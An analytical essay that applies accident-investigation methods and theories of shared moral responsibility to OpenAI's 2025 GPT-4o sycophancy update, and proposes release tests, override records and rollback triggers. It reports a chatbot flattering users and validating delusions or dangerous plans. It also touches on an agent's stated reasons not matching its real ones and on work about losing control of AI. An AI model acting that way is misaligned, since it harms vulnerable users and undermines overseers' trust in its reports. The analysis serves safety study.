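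Before the Challenger disaster, the warnings looked less clear than they do now. A flight with O-ring damage might be followed by several without any. The worst damage before the disaster came after three unusually cold nights in January 1985, but other factors had also caused damage, and nobody expected such cold again. By the middle of that year, O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted this erosion, so they took it as a sign that they understood the problem.

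NASA also required numbers to support a launch decision, though engineers could use hunches in the laboratory. The evening before the launch, 34 people discussed the cold in a two-hour teleconference, and all but two of the engineers agreed that their analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, because the people involved were following NASA's rules. She points out that if managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was warmer.

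The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen emphasised economic pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes three boundaries that an organisation has to stay within: it must not go bankrupt, overload its staff or become unsafe. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary, which is harder to see than a budget or a tiring shift. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, calls this gradual movement "drift into failure".

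Extra defences can hide the drift. If someone skips one check, nothing goes wrong because the others still work, so skipping it starts to look harmless. Meanwhile, other departments may be weakening the remaining checks.

Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had also put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. Reason adds that the crew was overworked and understaffed. People in several departments had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

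A computer model in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this kind of drift. That shows the theory is coherent, but we would need evidence from real organisations to know how often they drift for these reasons.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. People, teams and computers give instructions to keep a process safe, and they need feedback to know whether the instructions are working. Each also relies on a process model, a set of assumptions about the current state of the process. An accident can happen even if no part breaks, when a necessary instruction is missing, wrong or late, often because a process model is out of date. Leveson argues that the best models of accidents go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones.

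Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her general accident model. Investigators start with the process that went wrong, then examine the people and organisations that were supposed to control it. In *Engineering a Safer World*, her book on the approach, Leveson asks investigators to find out what information each decision-maker had and lacked, what pressures they faced and why their beliefs were wrong.

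MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The crew thought they were on runway 22 but took off from runway 26, which was too short. They had also chatted for 40 seconds when the rules required them to concentrate on the flight. An investigator could easily have stopped there and blamed the pilots.

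CAST requires an explanation of why taking off from the wrong runway made sense to the pilots. Construction had changed the route to the runway, but their chart didn't show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, which failed to include it in the crew's flight papers. A tired air traffic controller, working alone at two jobs, cleared them for take-off while they were waiting at the wrong runway. His superiors thought verbal guidance was enough to ensure that two controllers would be on duty. The airport had passed its last three government inspections and believed following the guidelines made it safe. It had no regular way for pilots to report that the layout was confusing.

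### Applying CAST to the April 2025 update

CAST can also organise what is known about the GPT-4o update. The analysis begins with the loss OpenAI wanted to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it. The loss is harm to users, such as a worsening mental health crisis or a dangerous decision. The hazard is that ChatGPT validates beliefs and plans it should question. OpenAI can control how the model responds, but not whether someone is ill when they open the app.

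Two safety constraints follow from the hazard. OpenAI must keep a seriously sycophantic model from reaching the public, and if one is released anyway, the company must detect and withdraw it before it does much harm.

The next step is to list the controls. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, a primary reward signal that had been restraining it, offline evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health. The company could also block the release, or monitor the model after launch and roll it back. Before launch, only the reward signal and the testers could do much about flattery, but OpenAI believes the update weakened the signal, and the testers had no veto.

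After setting out the events, investigators look at the process itself, in this case training. They suspect the failure is an interaction between changes rather than a broken part.

CAST then moves up through the organisation. The entries marked "inferred" go beyond what OpenAI or its employees have said.

| Decision-makers | What they knew | Feedback they lacked | Why the choice seemed reasonable |
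|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers preparing changes | Each change looked beneficial alone | A sycophancy score for the combined model | Clicks often identify bad answers; they expected later checks to catch side effects (inferred) |
| Evaluation staff | Behaviour tests generally looked good | Results from a sycophancy test | Other tests seemed more urgent (inferred) |
| Expert testers | The model felt slightly off | A standard for deciding when unease should stop a launch | A change in tone could be a matter of taste (inferred) |
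| A/B test analysts | Users liked the model and returned more often | Whether users later regretted its advice | The company treated return rates as a measure of success |
| People approving the launch | The numbers were good but some testers were uneasy | A clear account of what worried the testers | Two sources of data agreed, and personality problems did not formally block launches |
| Senior executives | Growth mattered, and some users had sent strange emails | The number of conversations that were feeding a crisis | A few emails seemed minor beside 500 million weekly users (inferred) |

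The row about approving the launch is the least certain, because the public accounts don't show how clearly the testers' concerns reached those people.

OpenAI has acknowledged two mistaken beliefs that help explain the other choices. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not proactively announce the change. It also had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who pictures users asking for help with code and emails may see excessive praise as an annoyance, but it looks much more dangerous if the user is deciding whether to stop taking medication.

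*Engineering a Safer World* also describes plan continuation, the tendency to stick to a plan after the evidence has changed. Clear evidence for a plan often comes early, while later evidence against it is weak and ambiguous. This may have happened with HH, which had good test scores and a successful A/B test before the testers said it felt off. Stopping would also have delayed the improvements in science and coding. This is an inference about the decision-makers' psychology, and their messages from the time might show that they weighed the evidence and got it wrong.

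CAST also examines communication. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not reached the release process, and the testers' Slack discussion may not have reached the people approving the launch. Similarly, at Lexington, Comair had received the notice about the airport but had not passed it to the crew.

Investigators then look at how the system changed over time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and had come to rely more on users' choices. The lack of a sycophancy test mattered more as people asked ChatGPT for more personal advice.

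The final step is to recommend changes. OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before launch;
- give expert testers' judgements more weight;
- block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good;
- sometimes give volunteers early access in return for direct feedback;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address most of the pre-launch failures. But OpenAI's list omits who can block a launch and the use of return rates as a measure of success. A full CAST investigation would have to examine both, because a better test may not help much if the person who sees the result is under pressure to ignore it.

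### How well the theories fit

In the Swiss cheese model, three checks look very safe if their weaknesses are independent. If the offline evaluations, the A/B test and the expert testers each miss one faulty model in ten, only one in 1,000 will get past all three. But if the offline evaluations and the A/B test always miss the same models, they provide no more protection than one check, and one in 100 will get through. If managers also overrule half of the expert testers' warnings, about one in 18 will get through.

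OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test probably shared a blind spot of this kind. The evaluations did not specifically test for sycophancy, and the A/B test measured approval, which flattery can increase. The A/B test may therefore have counted flattery in the model's favour, which is worse than missing it. Adding a sycophancy evaluation would fix the gap in the evaluations but not the problem with the A/B test. The expert testers were the most independent check, so their disagreement with the other two was especially valuable.

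Perrow's theory only partly fits the GPT-4o update. The changes may have interacted unexpectedly, but the release process was not tightly coupled, since OpenAI could have postponed the launch while it investigated the testers' concerns. Perrow also reserves the term "system accident" for cases where nobody did anything seriously wrong. He excludes Challenger and Chernobyl because people made large, avoidable mistakes. OpenAI had no sycophancy test and launched despite a warning, so by that standard the update looks preventable too.

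Vaughan's account of NASA's attitude to hunches fits much better. OpenAI included human judgement in its release process, but when testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers, it followed the numbers. There is less evidence that OpenAI had normalised flattery in Vaughan's sense. Staff had discussed the risk while continuing to release updates, but they may have been unable to measure it. The evidence would be much stronger if review documents showed that people had recorded excessive flattery and officially accepted it.

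Rasmussen's theory helps explain the longer history. OpenAI could see daily return rates, but it had no release test to show how close a model was to an unsafe level of flattery. Reason noticed a similar imbalance in other industries, where feedback about production is quick and clear, while feedback about safety often arrives late and is easy to misread. Both pressures in Rasmussen's model were probably present, since more users would help OpenAI compete and leaving out a new test would save its staff work.

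Rasmussen also warns that safety campaigns work only while they keep pushing against commercial pressure. OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and another over growth in October. This sequence fits his prediction that commercial pressure will return when a campaign fades, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had relaxed its safety work.

The main difference from these accidents is that OpenAI could reverse its decision. *Engineering a Safer World* borrows Rasmussen's idea of an error-tolerant system, in which people can notice a mistake and undo it before it causes unacceptable harm. NASA could not undo the Challenger launch, but OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then restored an earlier model. A company can reasonably accept more risk when it can correct a mistake that quickly.

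However, a quick rollback helps only if someone notices the problem. HH was so sycophantic that users made fun of it. A slightly less sycophantic model might have stayed in use for months, as GG may have done. A chatbot's harm is harder to see than a plane crash because it is spread across millions of private conversations. Restoring an earlier version also can't undo decisions people have already made on the chatbot's advice.

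### Hindsight and the search for a root cause

Anyone reading about the testers' concerns today knows the testers were right. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to assume that people were trying to do a good job, then find out what they were trying to achieve and what they could see. It also distinguishes available information from information people can readily observe. For example, a manager might have had access to the testers' Slack channel without knowing it contained anything important.

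A fair investigation would also look at OpenAI's successful updates. Perrow complains that accident investigators rarely check whether the conditions they find were also present at plants that had no accident. If testers often said that models felt off and most of those models turned out fine, their warning about HH would have been less informative.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious personality problem, and testers always notice it but also flag some harmless updates, so that they raise concerns about one update in three. A warning would mean a 30% chance of a serious problem. A manager who ignored it would see no serious problem seven times out of ten, and might become more confident in ignoring the next one. But a 30% chance of harming users could justify a week's delay. A decision can therefore be unreasonable even after correcting for hindsight, because people can be expected to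 investigate a serious risk even when it will probably come to nothing.

Investigators should also look for people who disagreed with the warning. Vaughan found that some Thiokol engineers had supported the Challenger launch, but only those who opposed it had testified. The OpenAI employees who spoke to journalists may similarly give an incomplete picture of what their colleagues thought at the time.

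Hindsight also tempts people to choose one root cause. The MIT lecture calls this "root cause seduction", because finding a single cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix that problem and are surprised when a similar accident happens again. Rasmussen argues that if someone had prevented the mistake that triggered an accident, a different mistake would probably have triggered an accident later.

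In the GPT-4o case, an investigator might name the thumbs-up signal as the root cause. But if OpenAI had removed the signal and still had no test for flattery, it could have released another model that learned to flatter from a different source.

A lab can't tell from a long list of causes what to fix first. Perrow describes how an investigation into two American fighter planes that mistakenly shot down two helicopters led to hundreds of corrective steps, most of them irrelevant, after one failure in more than 1,000 flights. A lab needs to find which changes contributed most to a failure and which weaknesses could cause another. For example, it can remove a harmful reward signal immediately, then take longer to find out why nobody caught it.

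### Blameless postmortems and just culture

Many software companies use blameless postmortems to learn from failures. After an outage, the people involved write down what happened, what they knew and what should change. They assume everyone acted in good faith and describe mistakes without looking for someone to punish. Willison compared OpenAI's longer account of the update to a good outage postmortem.

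The case for this approach comes largely from the system approach to error, which Reason (2000) contrasts with the person approach. The person approach attributes errors to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, while the system approach looks at people's working conditions and tries to build better defences. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people who blame unreliable individuals usually respond by removing them, retraining others, telling everyone to try harder, and adding rules or automation. None of these responses would have given OpenAI's testers a clearer way to stop the launch.

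Blame can also make people hide information. An engineer who expects to be fired over an unforeseen interaction has good reason not to mention a strange result she saw in testing. Her colleagues will learn more if she can report it safely.

Blameless postmortems can let managers escape responsibility. Even when a process did fail, someone designed it, set its deadlines and decided how many people would work on safety. When OpenAI writes "we decided to launch", readers can't tell whether a manager knowingly overruled a clear warning. Perrow argues that investigations often blame operators because retraining them is easier than redesigning the system. A company's own postmortem can instead be biased toward protecting the people in charge, by blaming nobody.

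The system approach doesn't require this. Vaughan argues that senior officials are responsible for safety because they set goals and decide how to use money and staff. CAST requires investigators to examine why each higher level of management allowed the failure below it. But critics still have a point, because an investigation can establish all this without any consequences for the managers.

A common reply is that organisations need a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but can still be disciplined for recklessness or deliberately hiding a risk. *Human Error*, a summary of Reason's 2000 paper, describes such a culture as a precondition for effective reporting. An OpenAI tester who mistook flattery for a change of tone should therefore be safe from punishment, but a manager who deliberately removed a clear warning from a launch report could still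 be disciplined.

It is harder to judge a manager who passed the warning along but decided to launch anyway. The decision could have been reasonable or reckless, depending on the content of the warning and the consequences of a delay. Dekker points out that the important question is often who gets to judge the choice. If the manager's own superiors had pushed for the launch, they may be too forgiving because the same evidence could make them look bad. A reviewer who had no part in the decision would be more credible, as long as she could see the original messages and not just a summary.

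### Using these methods for AI

AI companies have only partly adopted these ideas. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that leading labs' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions and expert forecasts but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius recommends exploring STPA, which is based on Leveson's theory and can be used before an accident happens.

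STPA examines each important instruction and asks how it could become unsafe. In the case of a rollback, an investigator might consider four possibilities:

- Nobody orders it when it is needed.
- Someone orders it but restores another harmful version.
- The order comes too late.
- The company ends the rollback too soon or continues it for too long.

If OpenAI had considered the second possibility before April 2025, it might have tested GG for sycophancy before choosing it as a safe version to restore. The method can't guarantee that someone will think of the right problem, but it makes people consider failures other than a broken component.

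Other researchers are adapting methods from aviation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a system that classifies accident causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, poor supervision and organisational influences. The paper recommends considering training and design choices as well as what an AI agent did just before an incident. It also notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI called for root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's methods to study how people might lose control of AI systems.

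These methods have had limited testing in AI. Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario and found possible causes that a less structured analysis might miss, but that doesn't show that a lab using it would have fewer incidents. A Google study of service reliability, which Mylius also discusses, provides more practical evidence. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and according to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the study concerned the reliability of a service, not a model's personality, and the causes of an incident are easier to recognise after it has happened.

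## Who is to blame when everyone contributed a little

An accident investigation can show why each choice seemed sensible at the time, but the people harmed may still want to know whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson noticed the same difficulty in governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

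People usually avoid the problem by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. A leader who publicly accepts full responsibility often improves his own standing and tends to end the search for anyone else at fault. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and how freely and knowingly.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her argument. In a software company, nobody makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of a system, those parts depend on other people's software, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers often start from a model that somebody else trained.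 Tülu 3 began as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the people who contributed to its flattery may include Meta employees who never worked on Tülu 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, as a classic example. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she tended to ignore them. Leveson, who analysed the case with Clark Turner, found it hard to blame any single person because each failing alone might not have been fatal.

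In Thompson's version of the problem, some individuals may well be to blame, but it is hard to say which. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use a stricter definition in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For them, the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold the group responsible but not any of its members. The public can't yet tell which version fits the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's records might show that a manager overruled a clear warning, or that everybody had a decent excuse.

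### How everyone can have an excuse

Most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The person must have contributed to the outcome, been able to know that her action might cause harm, and been free to act differently. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, adds that the action must have been faulty. In a large organisation, everyone involved in a bad release may be able to point to a condition she didn't meet.

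Suppose a launch stops only if two of three reviewers object, and all three notice that the model flatters people but say nothing. Each can truthfully say that her objection alone would have changed nothing. *Being implicated* discusses a similar case, in which three passers-by ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam that would take two of them to move. No single passer-by's indifference explains his death, yet it seems fair to be indignant at all three over it. The reviewers' excuse is equally weak, because any two silences were enough to let the launch go ahead. Porter and colleagues' test would therefore count all three as causes.

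Ignorance can be a much better excuse. In the hypothetical update with three changes, each change looked nearly harmless when tested alone. An engineer who tested her own change properly and reported the result honestly did nothing wrong, and she couldn't have known what it would do when combined with the other two.

Knowledge and control may also belong to different people. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with HH but had no veto, while the people who could have stopped the launch may not have known what worried the testers. Thompson (2014) describes the same split within organisations in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, but adds that those with the power to fix a defect often should know about it.

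Thompson still thinks that people give up on individual blame too soon. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise describe as "too quick" the claims that individual responsibility falls short. One of Thompson's remedies is to describe the failure more exactly. Perhaps nobody is to blame for all the damage from an oil spill, but particular people may be to blame for skipping the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, even if nobody is to blame for everything GPT-4o did to its users, somebody may be to blame for releasing HH without finding out what the testers had noticed.

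As a result, different people answer for different parts of the failure. Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that if no one person can dictate the outcome, a procedure that guarantees someone is responsible for each feature of it must allow different people to be responsible for different features.

In one of their examples, a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chairman chooses Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, but Charlie doesn't. The member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, so she is partly responsible for the committee hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the committee hiring a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist.

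The proof assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts. Employees often don't, so a real company can have failures for which nobody is to blame, even if its procedure looks complete. Thompson also accepts that the harm may be far out of proportion to people's mistakes, even after everyone has received a fair share of blame.

### A release that most reviewers oppose

A group can make a decision that most of its members think is wrong. Suppose a company releases a model if at least two of its three reviewers accept the model's quality and at least two accept its behaviour.

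| Reviewer | Quality acceptable? | Behaviour acceptable? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each test passes 2–1, so the company releases the model, although two of the three reviewers would not have done so.

Ben's vote on quality was decisive, so he contributed to a release he opposed. But to block it with his votes, he would have had to lie about the quality. Braham and van Hees hold people responsible only if they had a reasonable way to avoid contributing, and it isn't clear that lying on a review form is reasonable. Ben would have less of an excuse if he could have raised his objection with the head of the release but didn't. Asha sincerely thought the model was fine. The most obvious mistake was to collect votes on two separate questions without asking whether the reviewers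 wanted to release the model.

Asking them would create a different problem. The release would be voted down 2–1, and the company would have recorded the model as unacceptable while also recording its quality and behaviour, the only two requirements, as acceptable.

If the reviewers also vote on a third test, security, and each rejects the model on a different test, the model passes all three tests 2–1 even though no reviewer wants to release it. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) gives this version with three judges in a contract case. They must decide whether the defendant did what he is accused of, whether the contract forbade it and whether the contract was valid. Each judge says no to a different question, so none of them thinks the defendant is liable, but a majority says yes to each question, and those three answers together imply that he is.

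### Whether the organisation itself can be to blame

The philosopher Christian List, building on his work with Philip Pettit, uses the court case to argue that a group can be to blame without its members being to blame to the same degree. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* distinguishes this idea from a less controversial one, in which "collective responsibility" just means that several people each bear some responsibility.

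List's argument rests on the general result that a group deciding several connected questions by majority vote can't always follow the majority on every question without contradicting itself. To stay consistent, it must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. That position then belongs to the group, and calling it shorthand for what the members think would be misleading.

List considers an organisation fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions, which he also applies to people. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its choices. OpenAI seems to meet all three, since it had a written rule against flattery, staff who could report on the model's behaviour, and the freedom to delay the launch.

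He illustrates the need for group responsibility with the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster. Almost 200 people died, and an inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy about safety. Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm, partly because the law required a guilty individual.

An individualist would object that a company's conduct depends entirely on what its members do, so blaming the company must ultimately mean blaming them. List accepts the dependence but doesn't accept the conclusion. A person's movements depend on her muscles and on parts of her brain, but we say that the person acted, not her muscles.

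Comparing employees to muscles has a weakness, since an employee, unlike a muscle, can refuse to take part. List allows for that by blaming individuals who knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. He denies only that their blame must add up to the group's.

He also warns against assuming that a group must be to blame whenever its members are not, because sometimes nobody is. His example is a freak stampede in a town centre, where neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong and the crowd is too disorganised to count as an agent.

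Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the formal conditions behind the voting argument don't naturally describe how groups reach judgements or how they ought to. Real reviewers would probably talk before they voted, and Ben might persuade Asha that the model's behaviour was worse than she thought. Talking could make such splits rarer, though it can't guarantee agreement.

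Thompson's objection is more practical. If we blame only the organisation, every member gets the same blame or the same excuse. A tester who objected to HH would be judged no differently from a manager who overruled her. He makes a similar complaint about the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and said that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Readers who wanted to prevent another failure couldn't tell which jobs to redesign. Readers of OpenAI's "we decided to launch" face the same difficulty.

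### What changes when someone foresaw the risk

Krueger says that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "foreseen." That seems to weaken ignorance as an excuse, but by how much depends on what people foresaw and who knew about it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in about 2020 Krueger asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues defended Replika's use of the technology, arguing that adults should be free to do what they want. In 2021 a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the strange emails of March 2025 had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Krueger and Kwon may both be right, because Krueger was describing a general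 danger and Kwon was describing how it first appeared in ChatGPT.

People can deserve blame for a harm without predicting the details. Thompson argues that an executive need not foresee which workers will skip which procedure, because some faults are so common that any competent manager should guard against them. Krueger's warning gave OpenAI a reason to check whether training for approval was making its chatbot worse for vulnerable people, even though nobody could have learned from it that a thumbs-up signal might interact with memory in April 2025.

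The standard also rises as people learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms (programs that copy themselves) and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Today we wouldn't accept his failure to expect this as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about bugs, which can seem inevitable until better tools make them look like sloppy work. By 2025, Anthropic's test for sycophancy was about three years old, so a lab without such a test could hardly call flattery an unavoidable surprise.

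Foresight most clearly strengthens the case against the organisation, because List requires only reasonable access to the relevant information. OpenAI's staff had debated the dangers of AI companions in memos and on Slack, so the company is partly to blame if its engineers in 2025 never learned of that debate.

Another answer is to blame the people who designed the release process and chose its metrics. Thompson's account of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows how a design can be at fault. The US agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to promote it, and he thinks promotion would probably have taken priority even if the agency had not been corrupt. A company creates a similar conflict if it asks one manager both to increase how often users return and to decide whether a model is too flattering.

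How much these designers are to blame depends on whether they knew of the danger or should have asked about it. Counting visits in 2023 was ordinary product work, but it is harder to defend treating daily return rates as a measure of success in 2025 without checking whether people were becoming dependent. An organisation's design often results from many decisions and omissions over many years, however, so trying to identify its designers can raise the problem of many hands again.

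People who ignored a warning are easier to blame because they can't plead ignorance. But if only actual knowledge counted, a manager could avoid blame by never ordering the test. Thompson rejects this kind of excuse in the case of the credit rating agencies before the 2007 financial crisis. Some of their analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, while the banks paying for the ratings pressed for high ones. In his view, even executives who were unaware of the risk had no good excuse, because they should have known. A lab manager who avoids finding out about flattery may therefore deserve nearly as much blame as one who reads the results and ignores them.

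A duty to repair the harm doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw it. It fits what van de Poel and colleagues call forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to make sure that something happens. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and argues that when many harmless actions combine to cause harm, everyone who contributed should by default be responsible, whatever they intended. This is more plausible as a duty to fix the system than as a way to assign blame, because blaming everyone would condemn careful engineers along with reckless managers.

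If everyone who contributed is responsible, then so are the users whose clicks helped train the model. They could hardly have known what their clicks would do, and Cooper and colleagues warn that a company can shift blame onto harmed users who took part in development. The company should bear most of the duty to repair the model because it has far more power to do so.

When people share a duty, each may wait for someone else to act. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* argues that researchers can have a duty to organise when a morally urgent task is nobody's job, or when too many of the people whose job it is fail to act. The Slack channel in which OpenAI's Model Behavior team discussed sycophancy was a modest step in this direction.

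Van de Poel and colleagues hope that people will agree on a fair division of such duties if they help write the procedure. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this because people with different moral theories may disagree about what is fair. Even with a fair division of repairs, an injured user's family who wanted to know whether someone had ignored a warning would still have no answer.

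### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that computers were creating a "responsibility gap". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what computers do as computers grow more complex and harder to control. Language models seem to fit this description well, since nobody writes their behaviour line by line and even their developers can't fully predict it.

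One reply is that people still choose to release such a model. A company that knows it can't predict a model's behaviour has a good reason to test it widely, release it gradually and watch what happens. If it does none of these, its lack of control over the model is a poor excuse, because it still decided whether and how to release it.

Cooper and colleagues raise a different objection, that tracing harm through a chain of models and datasets is an "addressable technical challenge". Goodfire's success in tracing OLMo 2's harmful habit supports them. But tracing can close a gap in responsibility only if the gap exists because people didn't know who had contributed. If the person who chose the models that wrote the harmful replies had no reason to expect trouble, finding her doesn't make her blameworthy.

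Some of these responsibility gaps are probably real. For example, the OLMo 3 developers who paired two Qwen models had little reason to expect that this would encourage flattery. Later developers lose that excuse once researchers publish the cause, but new training methods may keep creating gaps, so a lab can't rely on a list of known dangers.

The GPT-4o update is a weaker example of a responsibility gap. Researchers already knew that training on approval could produce flattery, and OpenAI could have tested for it and delayed the launch.

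### When an AI does part of the development work

AI systems already help with some of this work, as Codex did when OpenAI traced the source of the goblins. A lab could also let an AI system suggest changes to training. Suppose Claude proposes lowering a reward weight, an engineer approves the change, and the next model flatters its users.

Claude would then be a cause of the flattery. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. The comparison fits a calculator better than an AI agent that plans experiments and explains its choices. List sees no conceptual reason why a future robot couldn't meet his conditions for responsibility. Even if Claude met them, the people who gave it the work would still be answerable for how they delegated and supervised that work, as they would be with a human employee.

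Suppose Claude proposes 200 changes a week and one engineer has to approve them. At ten minutes each, she spends more than 33 hours a week reviewing, and she may still miss what the changes do in combination. She could have rejected any of them, but whoever set her workload is probably more to blame, unless she hid the problem or approved changes without reading them.

Her company could ask other copies of Claude to help with the reviews. They would have more time, but they might miss the same problems as the first copy, so ten approvals could be little more reliable than one. The people who trained Claude would also have contributed to the mistake, perhaps without knowing that it would choose reward weights.

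AI agents may leave fuller records than busy engineers do, although an agent's stated reason for a change may not be what led to it. Suppose Claude wrote in a log that the lower weight seemed to increase flattery, and nobody read the log. No employee knew about the warning, but the company had reasonable access to it, which is all List's information condition requires. As AI does more of the work, it may therefore become easier to blame the company but harder to blame any of its employees.

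## Assigning responsibility before release and in court

A company can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding, before work on an update begins, who must answer for a trait such as flattery. That person then has role responsibility for the trait, whichever employee or AI agent causes it. After a bad release, an investigator can ask that person for an explanation without first finding the faulty change.

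Suppose a company makes an executive called Priya answerable for sycophancy in its chatbot. She needs to approve changes to the system prompt and memory feature as well as newly trained models, because those changes can also make the chatbot flatter people more. She also needs a reliable test for sycophancy, enough staff to run it and the power to stop a launch, or the company will blame her for problems she couldn't detect or prevent.

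### A test that can stop a launch

Priya should set the pass mark before anyone sees the candidate's score. Otherwise people who want to launch will argue for a mark the candidate meets.

The wording of the rule matters as much as the number. Suppose the current model is sycophantic in 4% of 2,000 test conversations and the candidate in 5%. The standard error of that difference is about 0.65 points, so chance could easily explain it. If Priya can block only models that are clearly worse, this one passes. Under such a rule, a worse model is more likely to pass when the test is small, because small tests rarely show a clear difference.

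The company could instead require the launch team to show that the candidate is at most one point worse. Suppose both models score 4%. With 2,000 conversations each, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, which is too wide to rule out a difference of more than one point. With 10,000 each, the margin is about 0.55 points and the candidate passes. This rule gives the launch team a reason to test more.

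Priya also needs a fixed limit, because if every release can be one point worse than the last, five releases can add five points without failing the test. And she should keep some of the test conversations away from the people who train the model, or they may end up training it to pass.

### Overrides, growth targets and rollbacks

A company may be right to launch a model despite a warning. The person who decides to launch should summarize the warning and write down why the benefits justify the risk and what evidence would show that the decision was wrong. Whoever gave the warning should approve the summary. With HH, an approved summary would have shown whether the testers were worried about flattery or only about tone.

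Priya shouldn't have a growth target, because a manager whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason to doubt any test that delays a popular model. Product managers can still argue for the launch. If they and Priya disagree, the chief executive can overrule her in writing and then answers for the result.

After release, the company needs a trigger for a rollback that doesn't depend on users making fun of the model. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 normally contains severe validation of a delusion, and Priya's staff check a random 100,000 conversations a day, so they expect about 10 severe cases. If the trigger is 20 cases in a day, chance alone will set it off roughly once in 290 days. A model that doubles the rate will set it off on just over half of days, giving the staff about a 78% chance of catching it within two days. This assumes they recognise severe cases reliably, which an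 automated grader may not do. They should also choose and test the version they would restore in advance, because it may have the same fault.

### What happened to OpenAI's promises

In May 2025, OpenAI promised, among other reforms, to explicitly approve model behaviour for every launch, but it did not say who would give that approval. Outsiders can check some of the promises much more easily than others.

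The promise to test for sycophancy has the clearest evidence behind it. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Sycophancy also fell sharply in early measurements from real use. Those measurements are more convincing than the scores because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5.

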